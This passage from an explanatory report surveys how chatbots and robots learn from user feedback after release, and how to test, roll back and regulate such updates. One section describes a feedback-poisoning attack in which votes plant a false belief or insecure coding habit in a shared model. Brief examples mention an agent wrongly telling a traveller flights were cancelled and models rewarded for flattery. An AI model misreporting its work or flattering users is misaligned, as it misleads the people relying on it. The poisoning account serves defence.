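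Jackson and colleagues also add the condition that the reward must "truly" capture what users want, which assumes that much of the problem is already solved. People can expose a fault only if they see it and object to it, and the company keeps the evidence. The traveller with a false booking can't see the failure, the user who enjoys flattery doesn't object, and Cursor originally threw away the broken tool calls. Real users are therefore a useful check on coding agents whose work they can run and test, but a much weaker one on advice, companionship, or work they can't inspect.

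### Do leading labs update public models continuously?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta continuously updates a general chatbot's weights from use, though they could do so without announcing it. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their account of Tab that most other providers release a named model every few months, but that is a competitor's description and may be out of date.

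SpaceX acquired Cursor, the company behind the closest documented case, in August 2026 (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). SpaceX also develops its own leading models. Cursor's *Composer* page still offers Composer 2.5 and links to the article about training on live users. The page doesn't specify whether the five-hour cycle still runs, and the announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention live updates. Even if the cycle continues, it updates a specialised coding model in batches, several times a day.

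Cursor and SpaceX use a slower method for their larger models. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering many kinds of interaction between developers and agents. Users' actions can therefore influence a later model without changing the one they are using. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* likewise presents a separate version with a larger base model and a longer training run.

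Elon Musk has also promised weekly improvements to Grok, but a company can release a new version every week without training it on that week's conversations. The promised release notes for each update suggest separate releases, although Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a retailer's blog post, infers that the model is learning continuously or receiving rapid finetuning.

Researchers are still working on catastrophic forgetting. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method to help language models retain knowledge during continual learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from continual backpropagation. Even if he is right, a public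 chatbot would still need a reliable way to decide which users' approval to learn from.

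## Robots corrected while they work

A robot arm makes many small decisions every second, and someone watching can react to a single movement in under a second. If the arm starts to tip a cup, that person can press a button, or take the controls and steady the cup. Programmers, by comparison, may take an hour to react to Composer's edits. The person watching can also usually see whether the job went well, unlike the airline customer who thanked an agent for cancelling flights that were still booked. When the person takes over, the system also records a better movement, whereas many complaints only point out that something was wrong.

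Physical control has its own difficulties. By the time a person presses a button to give feedback, the robot may have made several more decisions. The robot also has to practice in real time, and its mistakes can break things.

### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will reward

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the reward that the person would give for action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest prediction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up future rewards, TAMER uses only the next one, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already considered an action's consequences. The program doesn't learn from moments when the person presses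 neither key, since the person may not be paying attention.

When actions follow each other quickly, TAMER has to work out which one a key press refers to. It gives each recent action a share of the credit, equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it. If f(x) is the probability density of a reaction delay of x seconds, an action that began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it receives

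c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx.

Suppose delays are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and each action lasts 0.3 seconds. A robot brakes, turns left and moves forward, and then the person presses "good", worth +1.

| Action | Seconds before the press | Credit | Predicted reward before | Predicted reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Turn left | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
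| Move forward | 0.3 to 0 | 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The old predictions, weighted by credit, add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With one weight per action and a learning rate of 0.5, each prediction rises by 0.5 × 0.7 × its credit. The prediction for the left turn rises most, although the robot was already moving forward when the person pressed the key.

Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris, where each action takes long enough for a person to judge it separately. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while one earlier method needed 120 games to reach 50. Methods that searched over whole strategies eventually did far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could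 teach the program to play any better.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied the method to Nexi, a wheeled robot. Knox used a presentation remote with buttons for good, bad and emergency stop to teach it five behaviours, such as approaching an object or keeping a conversational distance from it. Each took between 5 and 27 minutes of active training. Sessions failed most often because the object had moved out of range of the tracking cameras, so the trainer was judging the robot's response to a position that the robot no longer had data on. An audible alarm solved this. The study had only one trainer, an expert, so it can't show how well other people would do.

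In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple reward model with a deep network that processes images. They trained its image-processing layers beforehand, so that fewer weights had to be learned from human feedback, and reused stored feedback between the trainer's key presses. After 15 minutes of feedback, their program played the Atari game Bowling better than people.

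### COACH: feedback as a judgement of improvement

TAMER treats a key press as a measure of how good an action is. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that people judge an action relative to what the learner usually does.

Researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. Each worker's dog behaved badly, passably or well for the first two rounds, then took a safe but roundabout route in the third. The workers gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. Their average feedback for the first step of that route was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking the same route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

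This pattern resembles the advantage used in reinforcement learning,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the total reward expected after action a, and V is the average of Q over the actions the learner currently tends to choose. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the dog nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 1. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −1, and the best route's own advantage is close to zero. A trainer who stops praising a dog that has learned the route is therefore giving accurate feedback.

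COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, puts the feedback f straight into the policy gradient,

w ← w + ηf ∇log π(a | s),

so it needs no separate model of reward or value. To allow for reaction time, it pairs each signal with an action from a fixed number of steps earlier and spreads some of the effect over the actions before that. The right delay depends on the task. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) succeeded with just over a second.

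One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small mobile robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that built on earlier lessons. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, and TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole trip, but TAMER can't apply a reward to such a long series of actions. The way TAMER interprets rewards can explain the forgetting. Suppose a burst of presses has taught it to predict a reward of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single later press, worth 1, pulls the first prediction down towards 1. Once that prediction falls below 3, the robot moves off, although the trainer has just praised it for staying. With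 COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

COACH provably reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the true advantage. A trainer can only estimate the advantage by observing the agent, and the dog experiment gives stronger evidence that the sign of people's feedback matches the advantage than that its size does.

### DAgger: corrections where the learner goes wrong

Unlike a button press, a demonstration shows the learner what it should have done, but experts rarely demonstrate how to recover from a beginner's mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this gap is so harmful in long tasks.

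Suppose that an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, as long as it stays in situations that the expert demonstrated. A mistake at step t may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it could get every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes can then reach about

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with T². With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 20 in 200. If the learner had also trained on the situations that its own mistakes lead to, and kept the same error rate there, it would expect only εT mistakes, or 0.1 and 0.2.

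DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, provides that training. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. Repeating this cycle limits the extra cost to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes are reversible. If a robot drops a box it can pick up again, u is small, but if it breaks a glass, u can be as large as T, and the cost may again grow with T².

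Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. Each round used one lap of about 1,000 steering labels at five per second, or a little over three minutes of human input. After 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes, the kart no longer fell off. A kart trained on ordinary expert laps didn't improve with more of them, since the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries.

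It is awkward for a person to label the correct steering while the learner steers the kart badly. Human-gated DAgger (2019) lets the learner act alone until the person decides to take control, then records what the person does. Most recent robot systems collect corrections this way.

### From practice sessions to supervised work

Alane Suhr and Yoav Artzi moved button feedback into a setting with many users. In their game, a person writes instructions for a partner controlled by a model and presses buttons to approve or disapprove while it carries them out. The system converts each press into an immediate reward for the actions it refers to, so it doesn't have to estimate long-term value. Suhr and Artzi paid the players and retrained the model only between rounds of play. Over thousands of interactions, the share of instructions that the model carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage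 points, and the feedback taught it roughly as much as demonstrations would have.

Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues presented in 2022, applied a similar cycle to robot arms that worked under supervision. An operator watched the robot and took over when necessary, and the system retrained on everything it had recorded. It treated each takeover as evidence about trust, a point *Training in Deployment* (2026) also makes when describing its weighted imitation. The operator's corrections received extra weight, while the robot's actions just before a takeover received little, because they had probably alarmed the operator. Compared with earlier methods, Sirius raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The system collected its data while the robots did their tasks, but it did so in a laboratory.

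HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues presented in 2024, combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. Robots learned precise tasks such as inserting computer memory and assembling a car dashboard, while a person used a 3D mouse to take over when they got stuck. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, success was close to perfect, about twice the average for imitation-based methods. The person supervised throughout but took over less and less.

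HIL-SERL keeps two data buffers. One holds everything that happens during training, and the other holds only demonstrations and takeovers. Each training batch draws half of its examples from each buffer. Suppose an hour of practice includes 6 minutes of takeovers, and the second buffer also contains 5 minutes of demonstrations. Takeovers then make up 10% of the first buffer and 6/11 of the second, so they supply about 32% of the training examples. A correction therefore has a large, immediate effect, while the rest of the batch still shows the robot how its own attempts turned out. The robots learned in a dedicated training phase, and each learned only one task at a time.

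### π∗0.6: learning which actions made progress

Larger robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained such a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The method, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, human takeovers and the robot's unaided attempts, including failures.

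A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, which is little information about a task of several minutes. A separate value model therefore learns to predict the number of steps left until success, and gives failed attempts a very low value. Written as a negative number, this prediction is the value V, and the advantage of an action is

A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

If the model first predicts 400 more steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot fumbles and the model predicts 380 instead, the advantage is −30.

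During training, RECAP then adds a short text to the robot model's input: "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counts as positive. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, so it can learn from its mistakes as examples of what the negative label means without learning to repeat them. This method also avoids computing the probability of each action, which the policy gradient requires. That probability is hard to compute because the action expert, the part of the model that produces movements, starts from random noise and refines it in several stages.

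RECAP labels every human correction as positive, whatever the value model predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that their expert operators always correct well. The assumption would be riskier with untrained users, who may take over needlessly or make things worse.

For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. The task allowed ten minutes per attempt, so the 720 attempts with takeovers lasted at most 120 hours in total, and the operator was in control for only part of that time. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but doubled by the end of the second. On espresso and varied laundry, robot practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry.

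Takeovers weren't always necessary. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised the number folded per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 unaided attempts raised its success rate to 97%.

The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours in a row and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory, but it did not learn continuously as it worked. Amin and colleagues collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model, and repeated the process. They retrained from the original pretrained model each time, because repeatedly updating the latest version could let it drift.

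### Fleets that share what they learn

A single robot encounters few situations, so several teams in 2026 connected many robots to one learner. *SOP* (2026) presents one such system, which can use either human-gated DAgger or RECAP. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves, packing shoes and brewing tea. The robots shared one model and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours.

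The central computer mixes data from two buffers, one holding earlier demonstrations, attempts and exploration, and the other holding current data from the fleet. It uses this mix to train a critic Q(s, a), which estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success. The critic's gradient with respect to the movement gives the direction of change that would raise this estimate, and training adjusts the robot model accordingly. During the run, only the action expert changes, while the much larger part that interprets images and language stays frozen. The robots receive a new version every 50 training steps, and the critic stays on the central computer.

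The critic's training target uses a high quantile of the estimated values of past actions, rather than their average. Suppose 70% of the recorded actions in a situation have an estimated value of 0.2 and the other 30% have 0.9. The average is 0.41, but the 80th percentile is 0.9, which is a better guide if the robot can learn to choose the good actions. When the values are widely spread, the system uses a lower quantile to avoid overconfidence.

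Takeovers go into the second buffer with the operator's actions, and receive a reward only if the task succeeds. Unlike RECAP, this system doesn't automatically treat the operator's actions as correct. Estimates that extended many steps ahead worked less well during the live run, possibly because they crossed from the robot's actions to the operator's within one recording. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated only one short sequence of movements ahead.

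| Training method | Average score on the four long tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.68 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.77 |
| The new method before the live run | 0.79 |
| The new method after the live run | 0.91 |

Wang and colleagues call their final average of 0.95 across all eight tasks a success rate, but evaluators scored each stage of the long tasks separately and gave half marks when a stage needed a second try. A robot that completes five of the six stages of making tea scores 0.83, even if the tea can't be drunk. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of RECAP, which they adapted to train one model on many tasks, so the comparison doesn't reproduce Physical Intelligence's results. The gain from 0.79 to 0.91 is the best evidence for learning from the fleet, because the method was the same before and after.

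*Training in Deployment* uses neither a value model nor success labels. Its learner accounts for whether each action came from the robot or a person. Learning continues in the background while the robot works, and the robot receives the improved model between attempts.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by contrast, 96 robots learn from their own attempts, without takeovers. Operators only record whether each attempt succeeded and reset the workspace.

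| System | What makes quick correction possible | When feedback changes behaviour | Where it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | A model of the trainer's reward | Almost immediately | Training sessions |
| COACH | Feedback used directly as an advantage | Almost immediately | Training sessions |
| DAgger | Labels for situations the learner reaches | After the next retraining | Training sessions |
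| Suhr and Artzi's agent | An immediate reward for each action | After the current round of games | Games with paid users |
| Sirius | Extra weight on takeovers | After the next retraining | Supervised work in a laboratory |
| HIL-SERL | Two buffers and a value model | During the same session | A training phase |
| RECAP | A value model and an advantage label in the input | After the next batch | Rounds of practice, followed by real work |
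| *Learning while Deploying* | A critic, two buffers and a small trainable action expert | Within the same four-hour run | A fleet experiment |
| *Training in Deployment* | A record of who produced each action | Between attempts | A supervised deployment session |

None of these results comes from a robot that learned from ordinary customers during months of service.

### The burden on the person

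The time an operator spends controlling a robot understates the work, because someone also has to watch the robot to know when to step in. If a robot attempts 100 tasks in an eight-hour day and succeeds at 80% of them, an operator who corrects every failure makes 20 corrections, or one every 24 minutes on average. If the robot succeeds at 99%, the operator watches all day to make one correction. A fleet of 96 robots with a 99% success rate would still produce 96 corrections a day, but it would need more operators or a way for robots to call for help before they fail.

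Amin and colleagues also found that takeovers interrupt the task, vary in quality even among experts, and do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They used takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it hadn't found, and left finer improvements to practice without takeovers. People still had to judge the outcomes of this practice and prepare each new attempt.

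As takeovers become rare, their absence becomes harder to interpret, because the robot may have improved or the operator may have stopped watching. TAMER and COACH learn nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, which is safe but leaves them little to learn from once the trainer is satisfied. *Training in Deployment* describes two other approaches. RLIF treats the signal to intervene as a reward, and MILE models when people intervene, so it can also learn when they don't. Both depend on an attentive operator. A developer can check attention by reviewing recordings of attempts without interventions and counting the faults the operator missed.

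Old corrections also become less useful. If half of every batch still comes from a buffer of demonstrations and takeovers, much of that half may address mistakes the robot no longer makes. Replaying this data protects earlier skills, but the robot can't learn from it how to handle a new fault. Later learning therefore depends more on outcomes, as in RECAP's unaided rounds.

At home there may be no operator. Someone who finds a badly folded shirt an hour later will probably refold it by hand, out of the robot's sight, so the robot will have no record of the better movement. Even if the person reported the bad fold, the robot would learn only that the attempt had failed, and a value model would have to estimate which of several thousand movements caused the failure.

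## Checking, releasing and withdrawing updates

The developer of a shared language model has to test each update before releasing it and be able to withdraw it afterwards. A bad update can reach a million people within hours, and its effects may show up only in conversations that the developer never reads. Problems are easier to notice in a robot, because someone standing beside it can usually see when it has learned a bad movement.

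### The release procedure

A cautious service takes every update through six steps.

1. Filter the incoming feedback. The judge discards reactions it can't interpret, and the service limits how many lessons one account can supply.
2. Train a candidate from the last version that completed all six steps, and record which lessons went into it.
3. Run fixed tests, with pass marks chosen before training. They should cover general abilities, earlier lessons, sycophancy, and refusals of harmful requests, which even harmless training data can weaken.
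4. Give the candidate to a small share of users.
5. Monitor those users' complaints, corrections and abandoned tasks, along with simple quantities such as answer length.
6. Promote the candidate to everyone, or restore the previous version.

Cursor's tests before each Composer release correspond to step 3. Step 4 is also common. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European policy research centre CERRE, developers often A/B test updated models on randomly selected users. Some let users opt in, and some offer private previews to chosen organisations. A random sample gives a fairer comparison because volunteers and chosen customers may not resemble ordinary users.

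The size of the sample determines which faults step 5 can find. Suppose that a million people each have three conversations a day, and an update causes a serious failure in one conversation out of 10,000. A full release would cause about 300 failures on the first day. If only 1% of users received the update, the developer would expect three failures in 30,000 conversations, with a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of seeing none. If the failure were ten times rarer, a one-day trial would miss it 74% of the time. It is safer to raise the share in stages, from 1% to 10% and then to everyone.

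A service that updates often should keep the previous checkpoint loaded so that it can withdraw a faulty update quickly. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. If the update also changed the system prompt, the judge or the memory store, the engineer has to restore those along with the weights. The engineer should also quarantine feedback from the faulty period, because training on it could bring the fault back.

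### Small losses that pass every test

Suppose a model scores 80% on the fixed tests, and the service blocks any candidate that scores more than one point below the version it would replace. If ten updates in a row each lose 0.4 points, the service blocks none of them, and the score falls to 76%. If the service also compares each candidate with the original model, using the same one-point limit, it blocks the third update, which scores 1.2 points below the original.

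The fixed comparison also makes a loss easier to detect, because the accumulated loss is much larger. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a fall from 80% to 79.6% takes about 158,000 test prompts per version, while detecting a fall from 80% to 76% takes about 1,700. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces these numbers, but noise will still often hide a loss of 0.4 points.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for software that diagnoses patients. The simulation tracked sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy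 patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points.

In one simulation, two measures steadily declined when the approval rule compared each new version only with the last approved one. Each version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Both measures therefore fell by 1.25 points every two updates, although each update looked like a reasonable trade. Ten such updates would lower each measure by 6.25 points.

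A rule that compares each candidate only with the first version still allows a model that has improved from 80% to 90% to fall back to 79%. In a second simulation, where the software improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, this rule performed about as badly as approving every candidate. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested rules that compare a candidate with every version approved so far, and these kept the drift under control. A developer with limited time can approximate this by comparing each candidate with the previous version, the original and the best version to date.

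Strict rules also delay good updates. In the second simulation, the rule that compared each update only with the last approved version had the highest average performance, because its more lenient statistical test approved improvements sooner. That rule works well while most updates are improvements, but a service can't assume this will always be the case.

Frequent testing also gives harmful updates more chances to pass by luck. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 candidates a year. If 200 of them were harmful and each had a 5% chance of passing, ten would reach users on average. One of the stricter rules instead sets an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds. If the developer divides the budget evenly, each round can have roughly a 1.3% chance of a bad approval.

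These guarantees assume that the data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual corrections for repeated testing fail when the data change. A chatbot's users change what they ask for, so an old score can become a poor measure of current performance. The developer should keep the baseline model as well as its score, and run it on fresh prompts alongside each candidate. Fresh prompts also make it harder for the system to pass by gradually adapting to a reused test.

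### Feedback meant to do harm

All these tests check for accidental damage. Someone may also give false feedback on purpose, and if all users share the same weights, one person's feedback can change everyone's answers.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only send prompts and vote on the model's answers. They simulated the feedback records, mixed them with ordinary preference data, and trained open models with 7 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the model to accept a false claim about an invented animal. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before this training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the form of the attack. The score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so the update would have passed a release test based on such benchmarks.

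The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It rarely repeated invented facts unless there was a great deal of false feedback. But in open-ended programming tasks, the attack made a model use an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already knows how to write than to teach it something new. This makes insecure habits a more realistic danger for a coding assistant than invented facts.

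The experiments don't show how well the attack would work on a commercial service, which may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. But in the multiple-choice tests, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data, which casts doubt on the idea that honest users will outweigh a dishonest one. If a service limits each account to 0.1% of a training batch, one account can contribute ten examples to a batch of 10,000 and a thousand to a batch of a million. A fixed number per account doesn't grow with the service, though it offers little protection against someone with many accounts.

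Hillel and colleagues call for auditing, data cleaning and more robust training, but their main experiments do not test any defences. Their results are another reason to keep a lesson out of shared weights until many unconnected users have supported it. A service can also check factual claims against a source instead of counting votes, and scan the candidate's code for known vulnerabilities.

### In-cell learning: updates that leave the released file recoverable

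If a harmful update passes the checks, an engineer needs to recover the earlier model exactly. Full finetuning and merged adapters both produce a new model file, but test reports, security reviews and customers' installations refer to the old one. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) proposes a way to keep the released file recoverable while the model learns.

The method relies on the fact that rounding gives a range of weights the same value. To save space, developers often release a model with 4-bit weights. Each weight then has one of 16 codes, and a scale shared by a small block of weights turns the code into a number. If the neighbouring values available to a weight are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, anything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. This interval is the weight's cell, and training can move the weight anywhere inside it without changing its code.

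Let ŵ be the released value, and M the distance from it to the nearer edge of the cell, less a small safety margin. The weight that the model actually uses is

w = ŵ + M tanh(su),

where u comes from a trained low-rank product BA, as in LoRA, and s is a fixed number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push w out of its cell. With a margin of 1% of the cell's width, M is 0.049 in the example, and w stays between 0.251 and 0.349. Rounding it with the original scale gives 0.3 again.

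The service stores the update as a separate file. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the released codes take up 12.2 gigabytes and the update takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. Deleting the update restores the released model. In the experiments, rounding also recovered the original codes, except for one weight in each of two long runs.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary LoRA adapter has the same advantage if the service never merges it. Confining the changes to the cells also limits how far each weight can move. When they forced trained adapters' changes into the cells, forgetting fell in all 16 runs that had trained successfully and could be compared, by amounts ranging from slight to very large. A separate adapter is simpler for a service that only needs to be able to remove an update.

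The lessons in these experiments were facts, not preferences. The method wrote 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts into published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models. The rounding argument does not depend on the kind of lesson, but it remains to be shown that a preference, such as one for shorter answers, fits into the cells as well as a fact, such as a date.

Learning in sequence was harder. After five further updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first. Replaying a sample of the earlier material raised this to 84.8%. Even with replay, however, the model trained in sequence recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on them all at once.

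Each update also leaves less room for the next, because it usually moves the weights closer to the edges of their cells. In one set of experiments, each update left roughly 80% of the remaining room, so five updates would leave about a third. The operator can make room by rounding the updated model again, but this creates a new released file with new codes. Liu and colleagues did so after every second task in a six-task sequence with an 8-billion-parameter model. With replay, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. However, its score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 on the first task to 0.376 on the last in one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in another.

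Even if the file of released weights can be recovered, users receive answers from those weights plus the update, and these answers can be worse. Over one six-task cycle, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points, of which 8.2 were lost after the first task. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that test results for the released model don't carry over to the updated one. The updated model therefore needs to go through the whole release procedure again.

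Withdrawing one update from the middle of a sequence is also hard. Normally the updates are merged, so an engineer can remove all of them together but can't remove only the second. Reserving part of each cell for each update would keep them separate but leave less room for each. The researchers also ran their tests with the weights expanded to full size, and have not yet built a version that serves the updated model as efficiently as the 4-bit original.

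### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Most uses of a general chatbot fall outside this category, but a company that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

Two provisions of the AI Act deal directly with learning after release. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that both remain after the July 2026 amendments. Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if recruiters interview only the applicants a hiring tool ranks highly, the tool gets no data on how good the others would have been, and its early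 biases go uncorrected. Interviewing a few lower-ranked applicants at random would supply the missing data. Article 15(5) also requires providers to protect against data poisoning where appropriate.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE concludes that learning from users can qualify for this exception if it stays within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

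To use this exception, a provider has to specify those limits before seeing the feedback. For a hiring tool, the documentation might list which weights can change, what feedback can change them, and how far accuracy may fall for any group of applicants. Limits for each group matter because routine retraining on recent applications can lower accuracy for one group and raise it for another while the average stays the same. Comparing each update with a fixed baseline also helps, because a series of permitted changes could otherwise take the system outside the range the assessor approved.

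Even an update within the plan can cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds after the operation. Recalibrating the first system can make it more accurate but still disrupt the second, even though the second has not changed. The fixed tests should therefore cover any other system that relies on the updated model's output.

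Two points were unsettled when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, before the Commission had issued guidelines. First, general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring a substantial change. Second, the Act exempts research and testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions", which might include giving a candidate update to 1% of users. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such trials, but general-purpose models appear to have none. CERRE's members, who include Apple and Microsoft, have an interest in how the Commission resolves these points.

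The high-risk rules don't apply yet. After the postponement of July 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a model of a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. A provider whose system keeps learning runs the risk that years of accumulated updates will count as a significant change.

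### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. It traditionally approved "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed later changes separately. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get future changes approved along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission for each one.

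For software that detects strokes in brain scans, the plan might allow retraining every three months on newly confirmed cases. It could require each version to match both the original and the best version so far, within a stated margin, on scans that arrived after training. The manufacturer would then have to write most of the release procedure before the first update. The choice of comparison matters as much as the margin, because comparing each version only with the last would permit the drift that Feng and colleagues simulated.

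Authorising a plan for occasional retraining is different from authorising a device that adapts by itself. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised devices with change control plans, but no adaptive AI devices.

### Deleting one person's influence

A user may ask a service to delete their data after the model has learned from it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Deleting the conversations may therefore not be enough, although whether the model's weights contain personal data depends on the case.

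Updates are easiest to withdraw from a person's memory store or personal adapter, because nobody else depends on either. The engineer deletes the person's notes, along with the notes' search index entries and anything derived from them, and discards or retrains the adapter.

A shared adapter is trained on many people's feedback, and subtracting one person's contribution doesn't work because each gradient depended on the weights left by earlier updates. The service has to go back to the last version that hadn't been trained on that person's feedback, then retrain on everyone else's feedback from that point on. If the adapter is updated weekly and the person joined in week 10, a withdrawal request at the end of the year means repeating 43 weeks of training.

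Dividing the users into groups reduces the retraining needed after a deletion. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019 to train separate models on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion affects only one model. With 20 shared adapters, each trained on a twentieth of the users, one request would require retraining one adapter on about a twentieth of the data. Twenty requests from random users would affect about 13 of the 20 adapters on average, so the benefit shrinks as requests accumulate. Each adapter also has less feedback to learn from.

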